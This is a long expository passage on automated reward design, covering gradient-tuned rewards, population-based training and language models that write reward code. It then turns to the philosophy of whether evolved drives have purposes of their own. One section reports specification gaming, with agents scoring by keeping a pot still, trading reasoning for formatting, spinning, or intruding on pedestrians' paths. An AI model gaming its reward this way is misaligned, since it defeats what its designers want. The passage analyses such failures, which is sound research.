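Engineers can often measure whether a robot has done its job, but that measurement may be a poor reward. A robot hand that has never turned a bottle cap gets no reward for its early attempts, so it has nothing to learn from. Usually, a specialist writes a more informative reward and adjusts it by trial and error. Automated reward design does this with an outer search, whose fitness function measures performance on the task the engineer wants done.

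### Adjusting a reward during an agent's life

An agent that plans turns its reward into behaviour by a fixed calculation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used this fact to replace exhaustive search. If the calculation is smooth, a designer can work out how a small change to the reward would change the behaviour. Their agent therefore chooses with some randomness, taking action a with probability

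μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the planner's value for action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher values.

The three-cell corridor shows what this randomness does. Take the agent that looks one step ahead and receives the bonus b on cell 1. It needs 1 + exp(−τb) steps on average to leave cell 0, and 1 + exp(−τ(1 − b)) steps to leave cell 1. Each circuit gives one meal, so fitness per step is

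U(b) = 1 / (2 + exp(−τb) + exp(−τ(1 − b)))

If τ is 5, U rises from 0.33 at b = 0 to 0.46 at b = 0.5 and then falls. Gradient ascent from b = 0 climbs to b = 0.5 and stays there. Without the randomness, fitness has a plateau there, with no gradient to follow. Randomness turns the plateau into a hill, which would help evolution too.

In practice U is unknown, so the algorithm estimates its gradient from experience. It keeps a decaying record of how each reward parameter influenced the agent's recent choices. When the agent scores, the algorithm shifts the parameters in the direction that makes those choices more likely. The reward changes within a single lifetime and typically settles at a local optimum.

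Sorg and colleagues tested the method on their grid of dead-end corridors. At every planning depth too short to guarantee that an agent could foresee a meal, agents that adjusted their reward ate more than those that kept the fitness-based reward. In another test, the agents planned with a map that left out the walls between corridors, and their reward was a table with one adjustable number for each combination of observation and action. Agents at every planning depth eventually ate at the best possible rate, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct map. A table this large can cancel any error in the map, which potential-based shaping cannot do. But it is also large enough to specify a complete policy, so a reward found this way does not necessarily express a general goal.

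### Gradients through a learner's update

Many agents learn a policy directly instead of planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to them. One neural network, with connection strengths θ, is the policy. A second, with strengths η, produces a learned reward that the agent receives on top of the task reward. Each round has two steps:

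θ′ = θ + α ∇J_both(θ)

η′ = η + β ∇J_task(θ′) × ∂θ′/∂η

J_both is the expected total of the two rewards, J_task is the expected task reward alone, and α and β are step sizes. The first line is an ordinary learning step. The second calculates how a different η would have changed that step, and whether the change would have increased the task reward.

If an agent presses a left and a right button equally often, and only the right button earns a task reward of 1, a learned reward η for pressing the right button can be adjusted as follows. The agent's preference for the right button is θ, and it presses that button with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). After a right press, learning changes θ by α(1 + η)(1 − p). With a learning rate α of 0.1, raising η by 1 would increase this change by 0.05. Expected task reward rises by p(1 − p), or about 0.25, per unit of θ. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.25 gives the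 effect of η on expected task reward, about 0.0125 per unit. This is positive, so η increases. If the right button earned −1 instead, the effect would be negative and η would decrease.

Agents with a learned reward outscored standard agents on all 15 Atari video games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them after adjustment for human scores. Tuning may explain part of this gain. Zheng, Oh and Singh tried several settings for their own agents on each game and reported the best results, but left the standard agents at their default settings. They did not tune their agents this way for five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of these robots but made the fifth perform worse.

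The researchers then trained agents on the learned reward alone, without the task reward. These agents did about as well as agents that received both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one, so the reward used to train an agent need not include the engineer's task reward.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

This method evaluates a reward by its effect on the next policy update, but exploration may bring benefits only much later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) instead trained a reward network over many lifetimes. Every lifetime began with a random policy, and only the reward network carried over. The network could use the agent's entire history within the current lifetime. Because a lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, following the gradient through all of them was infeasible. The researchers followed it through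 a limited number of updates and used a learned estimate of the task reward still to come.

In one grid world, the agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The learned reward drew it towards unvisited squares until it found the goal, then towards the goal. In another world, object B was always harmful, C was mildly good, and A could be either good or bad. The learned reward discouraged visits to B, encouraged the agent to try both A and C, and then favoured whichever was better. When A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, the reward for the current favourite became negative shortly before each swap, which made the agent less committed to it and quicker to adapt.

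Zheng and colleagues' search had to construct a novelty term from the agent's history, whereas Singh and colleagues had supplied the recency term in their foraging experiment. Unlike the recency term, the novelty term switched off when there was nothing left to find. Zheng and colleagues did, however, design worlds in which exploration would help.

The learned reward also worked for new agents with reversed controls, extra diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm, because it depended on the states an agent reached rather than the actions it took to reach them. Another method, which passed on a trained policy, did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed, but badly when the controls were reversed. Similarly, an inherited reward might stay useful when a species' body changes so much that its inherited movements no longer work.

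### Gradients compared with evolution

A gradient computed from one agent's experience shows which way to adjust every parameter of the reward, so gradient methods can train a reward network with thousands of connections. They require the equations by which the agent plans or learns, and the reward must affect those equations smoothly. Evolution usually gets a single score from each trained agent, but it requires nothing else, so it can treat the learner as a black box and can add or remove whole terms of a reward.

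The two methods can also find different rewards, because a gradient leads to a good reward near the starting point, whereas a population can explore several regions at once. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends evolution for problems with many local optima. Evolution also has an advantage when benefits come late. In the boxes experiment, the score covered the whole lifetime, so it included meals that came only in the second half. A gradient truncated after a few updates would depend on an accurate estimate of those meals.

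### Copying the best learners in a population

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game *Quake III Arena*, from screen pixels and game points. Because winning is a rare and delayed reward, each agent also had internal rewards for events in the game, and these rewards evolved in the population. In a large tournament, the agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

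*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* explains the general method, population-based training. When an agent is ready, the algorithm compares it with another chosen at random. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's policy and settings, and the algorithm then slightly changes the copied settings. If the settings include reward weights, the rewards evolve while the agents keep learning. No agent has to restart from a random policy, which saves a lot of computation.

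This inheritance of learned behaviour makes it hard to judge the rewards. A mediocre reward can spread because the agent that carries it happens to have a good policy. Population-based training also favours agents that improve quickly over those that improve later. The tournament results do not isolate the effect of the evolved rewards either, since the agents also had a new kind of network that worked on several timescales.

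*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) also used evolution to search for rewards that serve a designer's objective. Such searches have to find useful changes largely by chance, as did the genetic programming of rewards a decade earlier.

### Language models that write reward code

A language model can propose the kinds of changes to a reward function that an engineer might make. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave a language model the simulator's code and a description of the task, and it wrote a batch of reward functions. Their program trained an agent with each, then added the best reward function and a summary of its results to the instructions for the next batch. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 mutates and combines reward functions from a population, and people's feedback on the resulting behaviour determines each function's fitness.

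Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, use a similar loop without human feedback:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. **Train.** A standard learning algorithm trains an agent with each reward.
3. **Score.** The program measures how well each agent does the task, for example by its running speed or success rate. The agent never receives this score.
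4. **Keep.** A pool holds the five best rewards found so far. A new reward enters only if it beats the worst of them, which it replaces.
5. **Mutate and combine.** The model writes 16 more rewards under three sets of instructions. As the "Explorer" it departs from two rewards in the pool, as the "Guardian" it makes cautious corrections to the best one, and as the "Evolver" it combines parts of two and changes a few details.

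The second round uses 12 Explorers, and the fifth and final round uses none. By then the search has trained 80 agents, and the researchers retest the best reward with five random seeds.

One task was to lift a pot with two robot hands. The model's first reward was

reward = exp(−h) + 2 exp(−10g) + 0.5 exp(−2v)

where h is the total distance between the hands and the handles, g is the pot's distance from its goal, and v is a measure of how fast the pot moves and turns. The first round scored zero on this task, and the formula suggests why. When the pot is half a unit from the goal, the second term is worth only about 0.013, while a motionless pot earns 0.5 at every step. An agent could do well by holding the handles and keeping still.

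An Explorer's version rewarded stillness only near the goal, added a reward for upward movement, and made the pull towards the goal about 12 times stronger at that distance. A Guardian then capped the reward for upward movement and softened several other terms, and performance rose sharply. An Evolver then combined this revised reward with another from the pool.

### Gains over human-written rewards

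*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges reward functions in a tree, where each one is a revision of the one above it. The search explores both promising and neglected branches, so it can return to an early idea that a greedy search would have dropped.

Chang and colleagues compared four searches on six simulated robot tasks, with the same language model and the same number of trained agents. On their scale, 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 is the result of the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. One task, opening a cabinet, has a large effect on the averages, so the last column leaves it out:

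| Search | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| *REvolve*, with automatic feedback | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The published average for the automatic version of *REvolve* is 1.85, but its published task results average 1.97. The cabinet robot scored 0.12 with the human-written reward and 1.00 with the best search, which counts as an eightfold gain. Over the other five tasks, the best search improved on the human-written rewards by about 36%. It roughly doubled the score of a robot hand but made almost no difference to a four-legged walker. Chang and colleagues also tested eight two-handed tasks, and their search had the highest average success rate on all of them.

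The comparison gives the search 80 attempts with feedback, while the human-written reward stays fixed. An engineer who could train 80 agents might also have improved that reward. Part of the gain comes from revision rather than the number of attempts. Sixteen rewards written without revision gave a four-legged runner a best score of 4.83, below the 6.33 of the human-written reward. Twenty rewards spread over five rounds reached 6.08.

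### Cheaper scoring and a trained proposer

Scoring a candidate reward normally requires a full training run. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shortens this process for robots that move through crowds. It first checks whether each candidate ranks recorded journeys as a simple rule does, with success above progress and progress above collision. This takes minutes and trains no agents. The second stage uses the surviving rewards to train small policies for 8,000 steps, and only the third trains full policies, for ten million steps. Success rose from 89.4% with a human-written reward to 92.9% after the second stage and 93.2% after the third, so most of the gain came before any full training.

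In most of these systems, the language model itself never changes. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, instead train the model that proposes rewards, a small one with half a billion parameters. It writes a formula φ that combines a few checks supplied by people, such as whether an agent finished its task and how sensible its early, middle and late steps were. Another language model learns from that reward, and its score on separate validation tasks, v(φ), trains the proposer:

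gradient = 𝔼[v(φ) ∇ log π(φ)]

Here π(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes φ. Formulas that score better than others in the same batch become more likely. The method follows a gradient but, like evolution, needs only a score for each reward, so it does not have to calculate how the reward affected each learning update.

In a text-based household game, the discovered reward gave a 65.0% success rate on types of task not seen in training, compared with 56.3% for the best hand-designed reward and 29.7% for one that rewarded only success. A version that chose a new reward for each stage of training reached 76.4%. On school science tasks, this staged version raised success from 47.7% to 98.2% on familiar types of task, but only from 30.1% to 31.3% on unfamiliar ones.

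Cheng and colleagues also compared proposers with equal search budgets on school mathematics problems. The trained proposer's best reward led to 79.2% correct answers. The much larger GPT-4o, which read earlier results but was not trained on them, reached 77.2%, random formulas 76.5%, and a reward for correct answers alone 75.8%. Training the proposer therefore helped, but the search took many training runs. The household game required 128, with eight proposals in each of 16 rounds.

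### High scores and unwanted behaviour

Selection removes some bad rewards without human inspection, such as a reward for an agent keeping its pot still. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a plain average of the checks gave credit for neat formatting and numbered steps. Using it lowered the share of correct answers on the harder problems by up to 4.2 percentage points, apparently because the model traded reasoning for formatting. The search scored formulas only on correct answers and found some that avoided this loss. When the researchers reversed one check to penalise correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

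Selection offers no such protection when unwanted behaviour raises the score or leaves it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they measured more than success. One of their measures is how much of the time a robot spends in places that people are about to enter:

| Simulated crowd | Reward | Success | Collisions | Time in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
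| People may change goals | Human-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| People may change goals | Evolved | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| People keep their goals | Human-written | 94.0% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| People keep their goals | Evolved | 95.6% | 4.0% | 8.9% |

The robots with evolved rewards reached their goals more often and hit fewer people, but they intruded on people's paths about two to three times as much. Rewards from *Eureka* and another language-model method also increased intrusion, so the problem is not specific to one search method. A likely cause is that the rule for ranking recorded journeys was based only on success, progress and collisions. Adding intrusion to that rule and repeating the search would test this explanation. The simulated people ignored the robot, so the experiment cannot show how much real pedestrians would mind the intrusion.

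These results do not show how common such side effects are. Many studies report only the score that the search optimized. A running robot's forward speed, for example, does not show whether its gait would damage its joints. Chang and colleagues tell the language model to avoid rewards that an agent could exploit, but their pool keeps the highest-scoring rewards whether or not the model followed the instruction. Cheng and colleagues recommend that people inspect discovered rewards before using them, which is easier for a short formula than for a neural network.

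### Human text and human scores

The distinction between evolved and engineered drives is less clear when a language model writes the candidate rewards. Variation and selection determine the final reward, and no person wrote it. But mutation in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds was random, whereas a language model has learned from human-written text, including code. Even before selection, the first reward for lifting the pot had sensible terms for reaching the handles, approaching the goal and keeping the pot steady. The model's instructions add more human knowledge, for example by telling the Guardian to rely on "well-established, reliable reward design principles".

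Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the source of variation, here the language model proposing rewards, matters a lot. When they ran *Eureka* with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, its rewards averaged 0.63 on a scale where human-written rewards score 1. With the more capable GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, the average was 2.00. The cabinet task inflates the second figure, but selection worked the same way with both models, so the improvement came from better proposals.

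People also control selection by writing the task score or, in *REvolve*, by judging the behaviour themselves. Gao and colleagues let the language model influence which rewards to develop further by asking it to predict whether a reward would produce expert behaviour. Human text can then affect both which rewards appear and which the search pursues.

How much a reward draws on human designs therefore does not depend on whether the search resembles evolution. Zheng and colleagues used no population, mutation or recombination, but their reward network developed its own form of curiosity from an agent's history. Chang and colleagues used all three, but the ideas their search recombined came mostly from a model trained on human work.

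## Does a history of selection give a drive its purpose?

However much a search draws on human ideas, many philosophers of biology would expect the selection itself to matter, because they think a history of selection is what gives a thing its purpose. Their view supports an argument that evolved and engineered drives differ in principle:

1. A trait's purpose is the effect that led selection to preserve earlier copies of the trait.
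2. Evolutionary search preserves some reward functions rather than others because of their effects.
3. A reward that an engineer writes has no such history, so its only purpose is the one the engineer had in mind.
4. An evolved reward therefore has a purpose of its own, while an engineered reward has only a borrowed one.

"Purpose" here means what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood, whether or not anyone is conscious of that purpose.

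### Functions as selected effects

Larry Wright gave this view of purpose its modern form in 1973. In his analysis, pumping blood is the heart's function because hearts pump blood and that is why they are there. Philosophers call such accounts etiological, since they explain a thing's function by the causes that put it there. Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample, which Butlin (2022) retells in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Gas leaking from a hose poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, so the leak is still there because it releases gas. But releasing gas is not the leak's function.

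Ruth Millikan in 1984 and Karen Neander in 1991 developed accounts that require a history of copying and selection. These accounts exclude the leak, because a leak is not copied from earlier leaks. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, calls this the selected-effects theory. On this theory, a human heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier humans with hearts survive and reproduce, which explains why people have hearts today.

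The theory's main attraction is that it explains how something can malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Similarly, a mutation in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds might give an animal a negative weight for food after hundreds of generations of positive ones, and the animal would learn to avoid food. Its reward would be defective like the diseased heart, even though the program computed it correctly.

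The theory also has an awkward consequence for anything new. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, an essay on a philosophy blog, gives two examples: a new trait that immediately helps a bacterium survive but has no function until selection has acted on it over generations, and a newly invented gadget that clearly has a use but no evolutionary history. Millikan can account for the gadget because she allows functions to be derived. When a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern no chameleon has had before, the pattern's function is to match the background, because the skin's mechanism evolved to produce matches. Similarly, a new gadget can get its function from its inventor's intentions. An engineer's reward would then have a function from the moment it was written, but a derived one, as the argument from origin requires.

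### Duplicates without a history

Donald Davidson described the best-known problem case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks home, appears to recognise his friends and goes on writing philosophy. But his heart has no ancestors that pumped blood, so according to the selected-effects theory it is not for pumping blood, and his hunger is not for getting him to eat.

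Artificial life contains less extreme cases. In Ackley and Littman's world, a founder's random weights may happen to assign a high value to plants in every direction, so the founder learns to approach them. A distant descendant may inherit exactly the same weights. If selection preserved these weights because they led agents to food, the descendant's evaluation has the purpose of finding food and the founder's has no purpose, even though both agents learn in the same way.

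Millikan accepts this kind of result. She wrote in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, fears or hopes, even if it were conscious. In a 1996 paper on "swampkinds", she defended this by asking what makes things members of one kind. Humans resemble one another because they share a history, so a doctor can learn about one human heart by studying others. Swampman resembles humans only by accident, so facts about humans give us no reason to expect anything of him. Millikan also regards her theory as explaining what functions are, as chemistry explains what water is, and doesn't think intuitions about imaginary cases can refute it.

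This reply works better for Swampman than for the lucky founder. The founder's resemblance to its descendants is only partly accidental, because the same program runs all of them and only the founder's weights came from luck. An observer could safely use what the descendants learn to predict what the founder will learn. Knowing the history of the weights would not improve the prediction, but it would explain why so many later agents have those weights. A drive's selected function therefore explains why the drive is common, and two agents can behave identically even if only one of them has a drive with that function.

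### What evolutionary search selects for

A reward can survive an evolutionary search for reasons other than its own effects. Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a feature from selection *for* it, and Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that nobody could sustain claims about biological functions without this distinction. When a mediocre reward spreads in population-based training because the agent that carries it has a good policy, the reward is selected but not selected *for*, so it gains no function by spreading.

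Chance can also produce an evolved reward. Kanagawa and Doya's reward for eating evolved in every run of their main experiment, which is good evidence that it was selected for. Their reward for movement was positive in some runs and negative in others, so some of its values may be due to drift. Similarly, the bonus in the three-cell corridor has a function even though its exact size has none.

Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the theory counts only recent selection, so a trait can also lose its function. In Ackley and Littman's long run, agents came to be born with a tendency to approach food. If selection then stopped preserving their evaluation of food, the evaluation became a vestige under this version, like the eyes of a cave fish, even though the agents' remote ancestors had depended on it.

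Even where selection clearly preserved a drive, the history of that selection may not settle what the drive is for. *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995) discusses the example of frogs, which flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving spots that in the wild are nearly always flies. Jerry Fodor argued that evolution therefore cannot determine whether the frog's eye detects flies or just small dark things. Dennett imagines moving the frogs to a zoo where keepers launch food pellets past them. If frogs that are better at detecting pellets leave more offspring, then after some generations the frogs' eyes are for detecting pellets, though this doesn't become true at any exact moment.

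The same uncertainty affects the reward for eating. In Kanagawa and Doya's main experiment, every piece of food added one unit of energy, so selection could not distinguish a reward for eating from a reward for gaining energy. Moving the population to a world where some food had no energy would begin to separate the two, just as moving the frogs to the zoo would in Dennett's example. Dennett does not see this uncertainty as a defect in the theory, because selection in a new environment works on variation that made no difference in the old one.

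An engineer can specify a drive's purpose more precisely than selection does, for instance by deciding in advance that a robot should value energy rather than eating itself. If a drive needed a more definite purpose for that purpose to count as its own, evolved drives would often meet the standard less well than engineered ones.

### Learning within one lifetime

Fred Dretske set a different requirement in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He concluded that what an animal's internal states represent can explain its behaviour only if the individual animal learned that behaviour. As Butlin explains the theory, an internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

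Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before it learns this, its visual system already enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also needs an internal state correlated with the season. But evolution, rather than learning, connected that state to the change of colour, so the plant does not act.

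In the Avida lineage where a single mutation produced learning, Dretske's theory would count the offspring's turns after storing a cue as actions, but not the parent's reflex retreat from empty squares. Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin thinks the learning requirement needs more justification but grants it to examine a different problem.

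Dretske's three conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an artificial neural network that labels photographs, learned to give the label "panda" when its internal activity matched pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions but pursues nothing. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the consequences of the system's outputs. AlexNet's labels had no effect on which picture came next, and its training supplied the correct label each time. A reinforcement learner such as the Q-learning forager meets Butlin's condition, because its actions affect what it encounters next and it learns to choose them for the reward they eventually bring.

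Butlin holds that all and only agents of this kind have goals, and that a system's history determines whether it is one. On this view, a network trained on examples of a reinforcement learner's choices would not be an agent, even if it came to make the same choices, because its own training was never sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. This is a realistic version of the Swampman case, on which Butlin agrees with Millikan.

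But neither Dretske's test nor Butlin's distinguishes an evolved reward from an engineered one. A forager passes both tests whether it learns from an evolved reward or from one its programmer wrote. Learning gives a purpose to the routes and habits the forager acquires, but it cannot give one to a reward that stays fixed for life. The agents that Sorg and colleagues built to adjust their own rewards are an exception, because feedback during the agent's life helped to determine the reward.

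Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because it would have to be a product of learning and no product of learning can be artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* had already mentioned learning in artificial networks. Learning machines are now common, so Dretske's requirement no longer rules out machines just for being artificial.

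### Dennett's robot

Dennett accepts that history determines function but denies that this sets people apart from machines. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he imagines someone who wants to experience life in the twenty-fifth century and has to sleep in a capsule until then. The capsule will need power and protection for about 400 years. If it were fixed at a well-chosen site, it could not move if the site became dangerous, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it around, find energy and avoid threats.

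Nobody will be awake to give the robot instructions, and other people's robots may compete with it for energy. It has to make its own plans from one overall goal, keeping its owner alive. These plans may include decades-long projects that its owner never imagined. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

However sophisticated the robot becomes, its purposes seem to derive from its owner's. Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes bodies as survival machines for genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it was built to preserve its owner, then human purposes are derived because natural selection shaped humans to preserve their genes. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about food. Dennett writes that human intentionality is "highly derived", just like that of robots, maps and books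 (quoted in Nanay 2006, *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*). In *Postscript, 1994*, he stood by the argument and was puzzled that philosophers dismissed it, since he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

If Dennett is right, the argument from origin fails at its last step, because an evolved reward's history of selection makes its purpose derived as well.

Nanay gives two reasons for thinking that natural selection does not give people purposes the way a programmer gives them to a computer. The first comes from Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. On his view, an animal has a trait because a mutation produced it in an ancestor and the animal inherited it, and it makes no difference whether the animal's uncle died without offspring. Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

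Kanagawa and Doya's reward for eating shows how this can happen. Most mutations were tiny, so a weight of 4 was very unlikely to arise in one step from the founders' weights near zero, but quite likely from a weight of 3.9. By repeatedly favouring higher weights, selection produced parents whose offspring could have still higher ones. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, tested a fixed list of 54,000 rewards. Selection explains why they kept the winning reward, but not how it got its values. Neander concedes Sober's point for selection of this kind.

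Nanay's other objection is about what makes two traits the same type. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed that corkscrew, or others of its type, to open them. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so the person's own heart gets its function from them only if it is the same type of trait. Defining the type by function would be circular. Defining it by shape would exclude malformed hearts, and defining it by descent would make an eagle's wing the same type of trait as an amphibian's foreleg.

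This objection applies to the selected-effects theory itself as well as to Dennett's use of it. It does not apply to most evolved rewards, because each inherited weight has a fixed place in the formula. A child's weight for food is the same trait as its parent's because the program multiplies both by the number of items eaten. These simulated drives therefore have clearer selection histories than hearts do, but only because a person decided in advance what each number would stand for. In Niekum's evolved programs, the parts had no fixed places because evolution could rearrange them.

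Dennett's two cases also differ in a simpler way: the robot's owner already wanted to stay alive, and the robot's purpose derives from that wish, whereas genes have no wishes. Dennett puts their "interests" in quotation marks. Nanay points out that a programmer has a plan before the program exists and natural selection has none, but doesn't think Dennett needs to worry about this. It does matter for the argument from origin, because a derived purpose has to belong to someone else first. Natural selection can give a drive a purpose that nobody had before. It is less clear whether simulated selection can, because the people who run a simulation do have plans.

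### Selection by people and by training

Breeding combines selection with human plans. Gary Varner holds that living things get their functions from natural selection and artifacts get theirs from their designers' intentions. He uses this to argue that plants, unlike machines, have interests of their own. Moosavi objects that Varner does not explain why only natural selection should count. John Basl and Ronald Sandler made a similar case in 2013 using organisms that biologists design and build, which Basl describes in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* as both artifacts and organisms. If designed bacteria have functions in the same sense as wild ones, selection by people can confer functions too.

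Dennett cites Darwin's description of breeders who changed their animals without meaning to, and argues that people select artifacts in the same way when they come to rely on them habitually for a new use. Old flat irons, for example, now sell as bookends. Inventors therefore do not have the final say over what their inventions are for. Dennett extends this to robots whose design has changed in response to their surroundings in ways their makers did not foresee and can no longer decipher.

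When Yaeger and colleagues selected Polyworld organisms for the complexity of their neural activity, the organisms scored highly by spinning around. According to the selected-effects theory, the purpose of the spinning was to raise the score, though the researchers presumably hoped for something more interesting. The purpose that selection confers thus depends on the test that people actually apply, which may not match what they want.

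Training may also give rise to functions. Butlin draws on Nicholas Shea, who argues that features can persist because of their effects through learning from feedback as well as through natural selection. Training a neural network preserves combinations of connection strengths that have the right effects and changes those that don't. Butlin thinks the comparison with natural selection is imperfect but close enough to justify speaking of functions.

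Justin Garson's generalised selected-effects theory is somewhat stricter. It defines a trait's function as the activity that helped the trait to reproduce, or simply to be retained, better than its rivals in a population. Because retention is enough, the definition covers trial-and-error learning and the competition between connections in a growing brain, neither of which requires reproduction.

The two accounts may disagree about rewards tuned by gradients, such as Zheng and colleagues' reward network. On Butlin's account, the network's connection strengths have functions because feedback stabilised them for their effects. On Garson's account, it is harder to say they have functions, because a gradient method normally adjusts a single network and has no rivals to choose from. It would be odd if this made a deep difference, though, because replacing the gradient with a method that tries several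 small changes and keeps the best would create rivals and could produce nearly the same reward.

If training confers functions, an engineered reward often has a purpose beyond its designer's. Engineers usually adjust a reward by trial and error and keep one version because earlier ones had worse effects. If other laboratories then copy that version because agents learn well from it, it has been both selected over alternatives and reproduced. Only a reward that an engineer writes and uses without testing clearly lacks a history of selection.

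### Is simulated selection a kind of design?

One might reply that all selection inside a computer is really design, since a person wrote every rule of the simulated world. But people fix very different things in different searches. The table runs roughly from the searches in which they fixed most to those in which they fixed least:

| Search | Measure of success | What the reward can depend on | Energy costs | Source of new candidates |
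|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, boxes | Meals, chosen by people | Hunger and box status, chosen by people | None | List of values chosen by people |
| Chang and colleagues, robot tasks | Task score written by people | Whatever the language model selects from the simulator | None in the selection | Language model trained on human text |
| Zheng and colleagues, many lifetimes | Task reward written by people | The agent's whole history | None in the selection | Gradient |
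| Kanagawa and Doya, prey and predators | No score | Four terms chosen by people | Set by people | Random mutation |
| Ackley and Littman | No score | 28 inputs chosen by people | Set by people | Mutation and recombination |

The order is debatable, because a search can be open in some respects but not others. Kanagawa and Doya, for example, wrote no fitness score, but they allowed only four reward terms and chose how much energy agents would use after testing which amounts drove populations extinct.

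The experimenters also selected among runs by excluding those that ended in extinction. Basl counts something as an organism's end only if selection favoured it among individual organisms. If predators' dislike of eating prey is common in the published runs mainly because greedier populations died out, then it came from selection between whole runs and would not count as the predators' end by Basl's standard.

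Whether this amounts to design depends on what a designer must contribute. In one sense, designing a drive means deciding what it should be for and then producing it. The sleeper in Dennett's story does this, and so does an engineer who writes a reward for lifting a pot. Kanagawa and Doya did not do this when some of their agents evolved a liking for movement, which the researchers had not expected, or for pits. The researchers' choices made these rewards possible, but they did not plan them.

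In a looser sense, people design whatever results from conditions they set up on purpose. All simulated evolution then counts as design, but so does much that nobody would normally call design, such as the antibiotic resistance that bacteria evolve in a laboratory dish. The researcher chose the drug and the dose, but the resistance still has the purpose of helping the bacteria survive the drug, whether or not the researcher wanted it to evolve.

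Searches with a written score fall between these cases. Singh and colleagues defined a successful life by the number of meals eaten, and their search found a reward for opening boxes that served this goal. The purpose of opening boxes is to get food, both because selection favoured it for that effect and because the researchers chose to count meals. The two purposes coincide, so the history of selection does not make the drive independent of human purposes. In a world with no score, the purpose of the reward for eating is to keep an animal alive and fertile, which the researchers needed for their experiment but did not write down as a target.

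Under the etiological theory, a reward's purpose depends on whether the reward is there because of what earlier copies of it did, not on how much a person contributed. In the theory's broad form, the rewards from every search in the table count as having selected purposes, and so does a hand-written reward that an engineer revised after several failures. A stricter version could require a population with parents and offspring. That would exclude the gradient-tuned network and the winner of Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, although no person wrote either reward in its final form. It would include Chang and colleagues' rewards, which descend from earlier ones but consist largely of ideas that a language model learned from people. Under either version, some rewards with a great deal of human content count as having selected purposes, and a hand-written reward can gain one if people keep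 copying it because it works.

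## Is a drive the agent's own because of its origin or its present organisation?

A drive can have a purpose without mattering to the system that has it. A thermostat's purpose is to keep a room warm, but it loses nothing if the room freezes. The e-puck robots' hunger counter can also reach its maximum without harming them. A thousand generations of selection might give that counter a purpose, but one could still doubt that hunger was bad for the robots.

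### Needs and objectives

*What Computers Can't Do* (Hubert Dreyfus, 1972) contrasted human needs with the list of objectives and priorities that a programmer gives a machine. The machine consults its list at intervals to check its progress, whereas human needs, Dreyfus argued, shape what people notice. In one example, a horse-racing bettor reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died, and bets against the usual form because this jockey is easily upset. The news stands out because the bettor wants to win. A machine would have to retrieve every fact about the jockey, including a cousin's election as dogcatcher, and work out what followed from each.

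This was partly a prediction about what machines could do, and that prediction has failed, since language models can pick out the relevant fact in a story like this one without needing to win anything. Dreyfus's account of what a need is does not depend on the prediction.

The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had written that genes build drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain into the brain. Dreyfus denied that people start life with a "genetic table of needs". He thought that a person at first feels only restless, and discovers what the need was when something satisfies it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and it then seems to him that he had lacked her all along.

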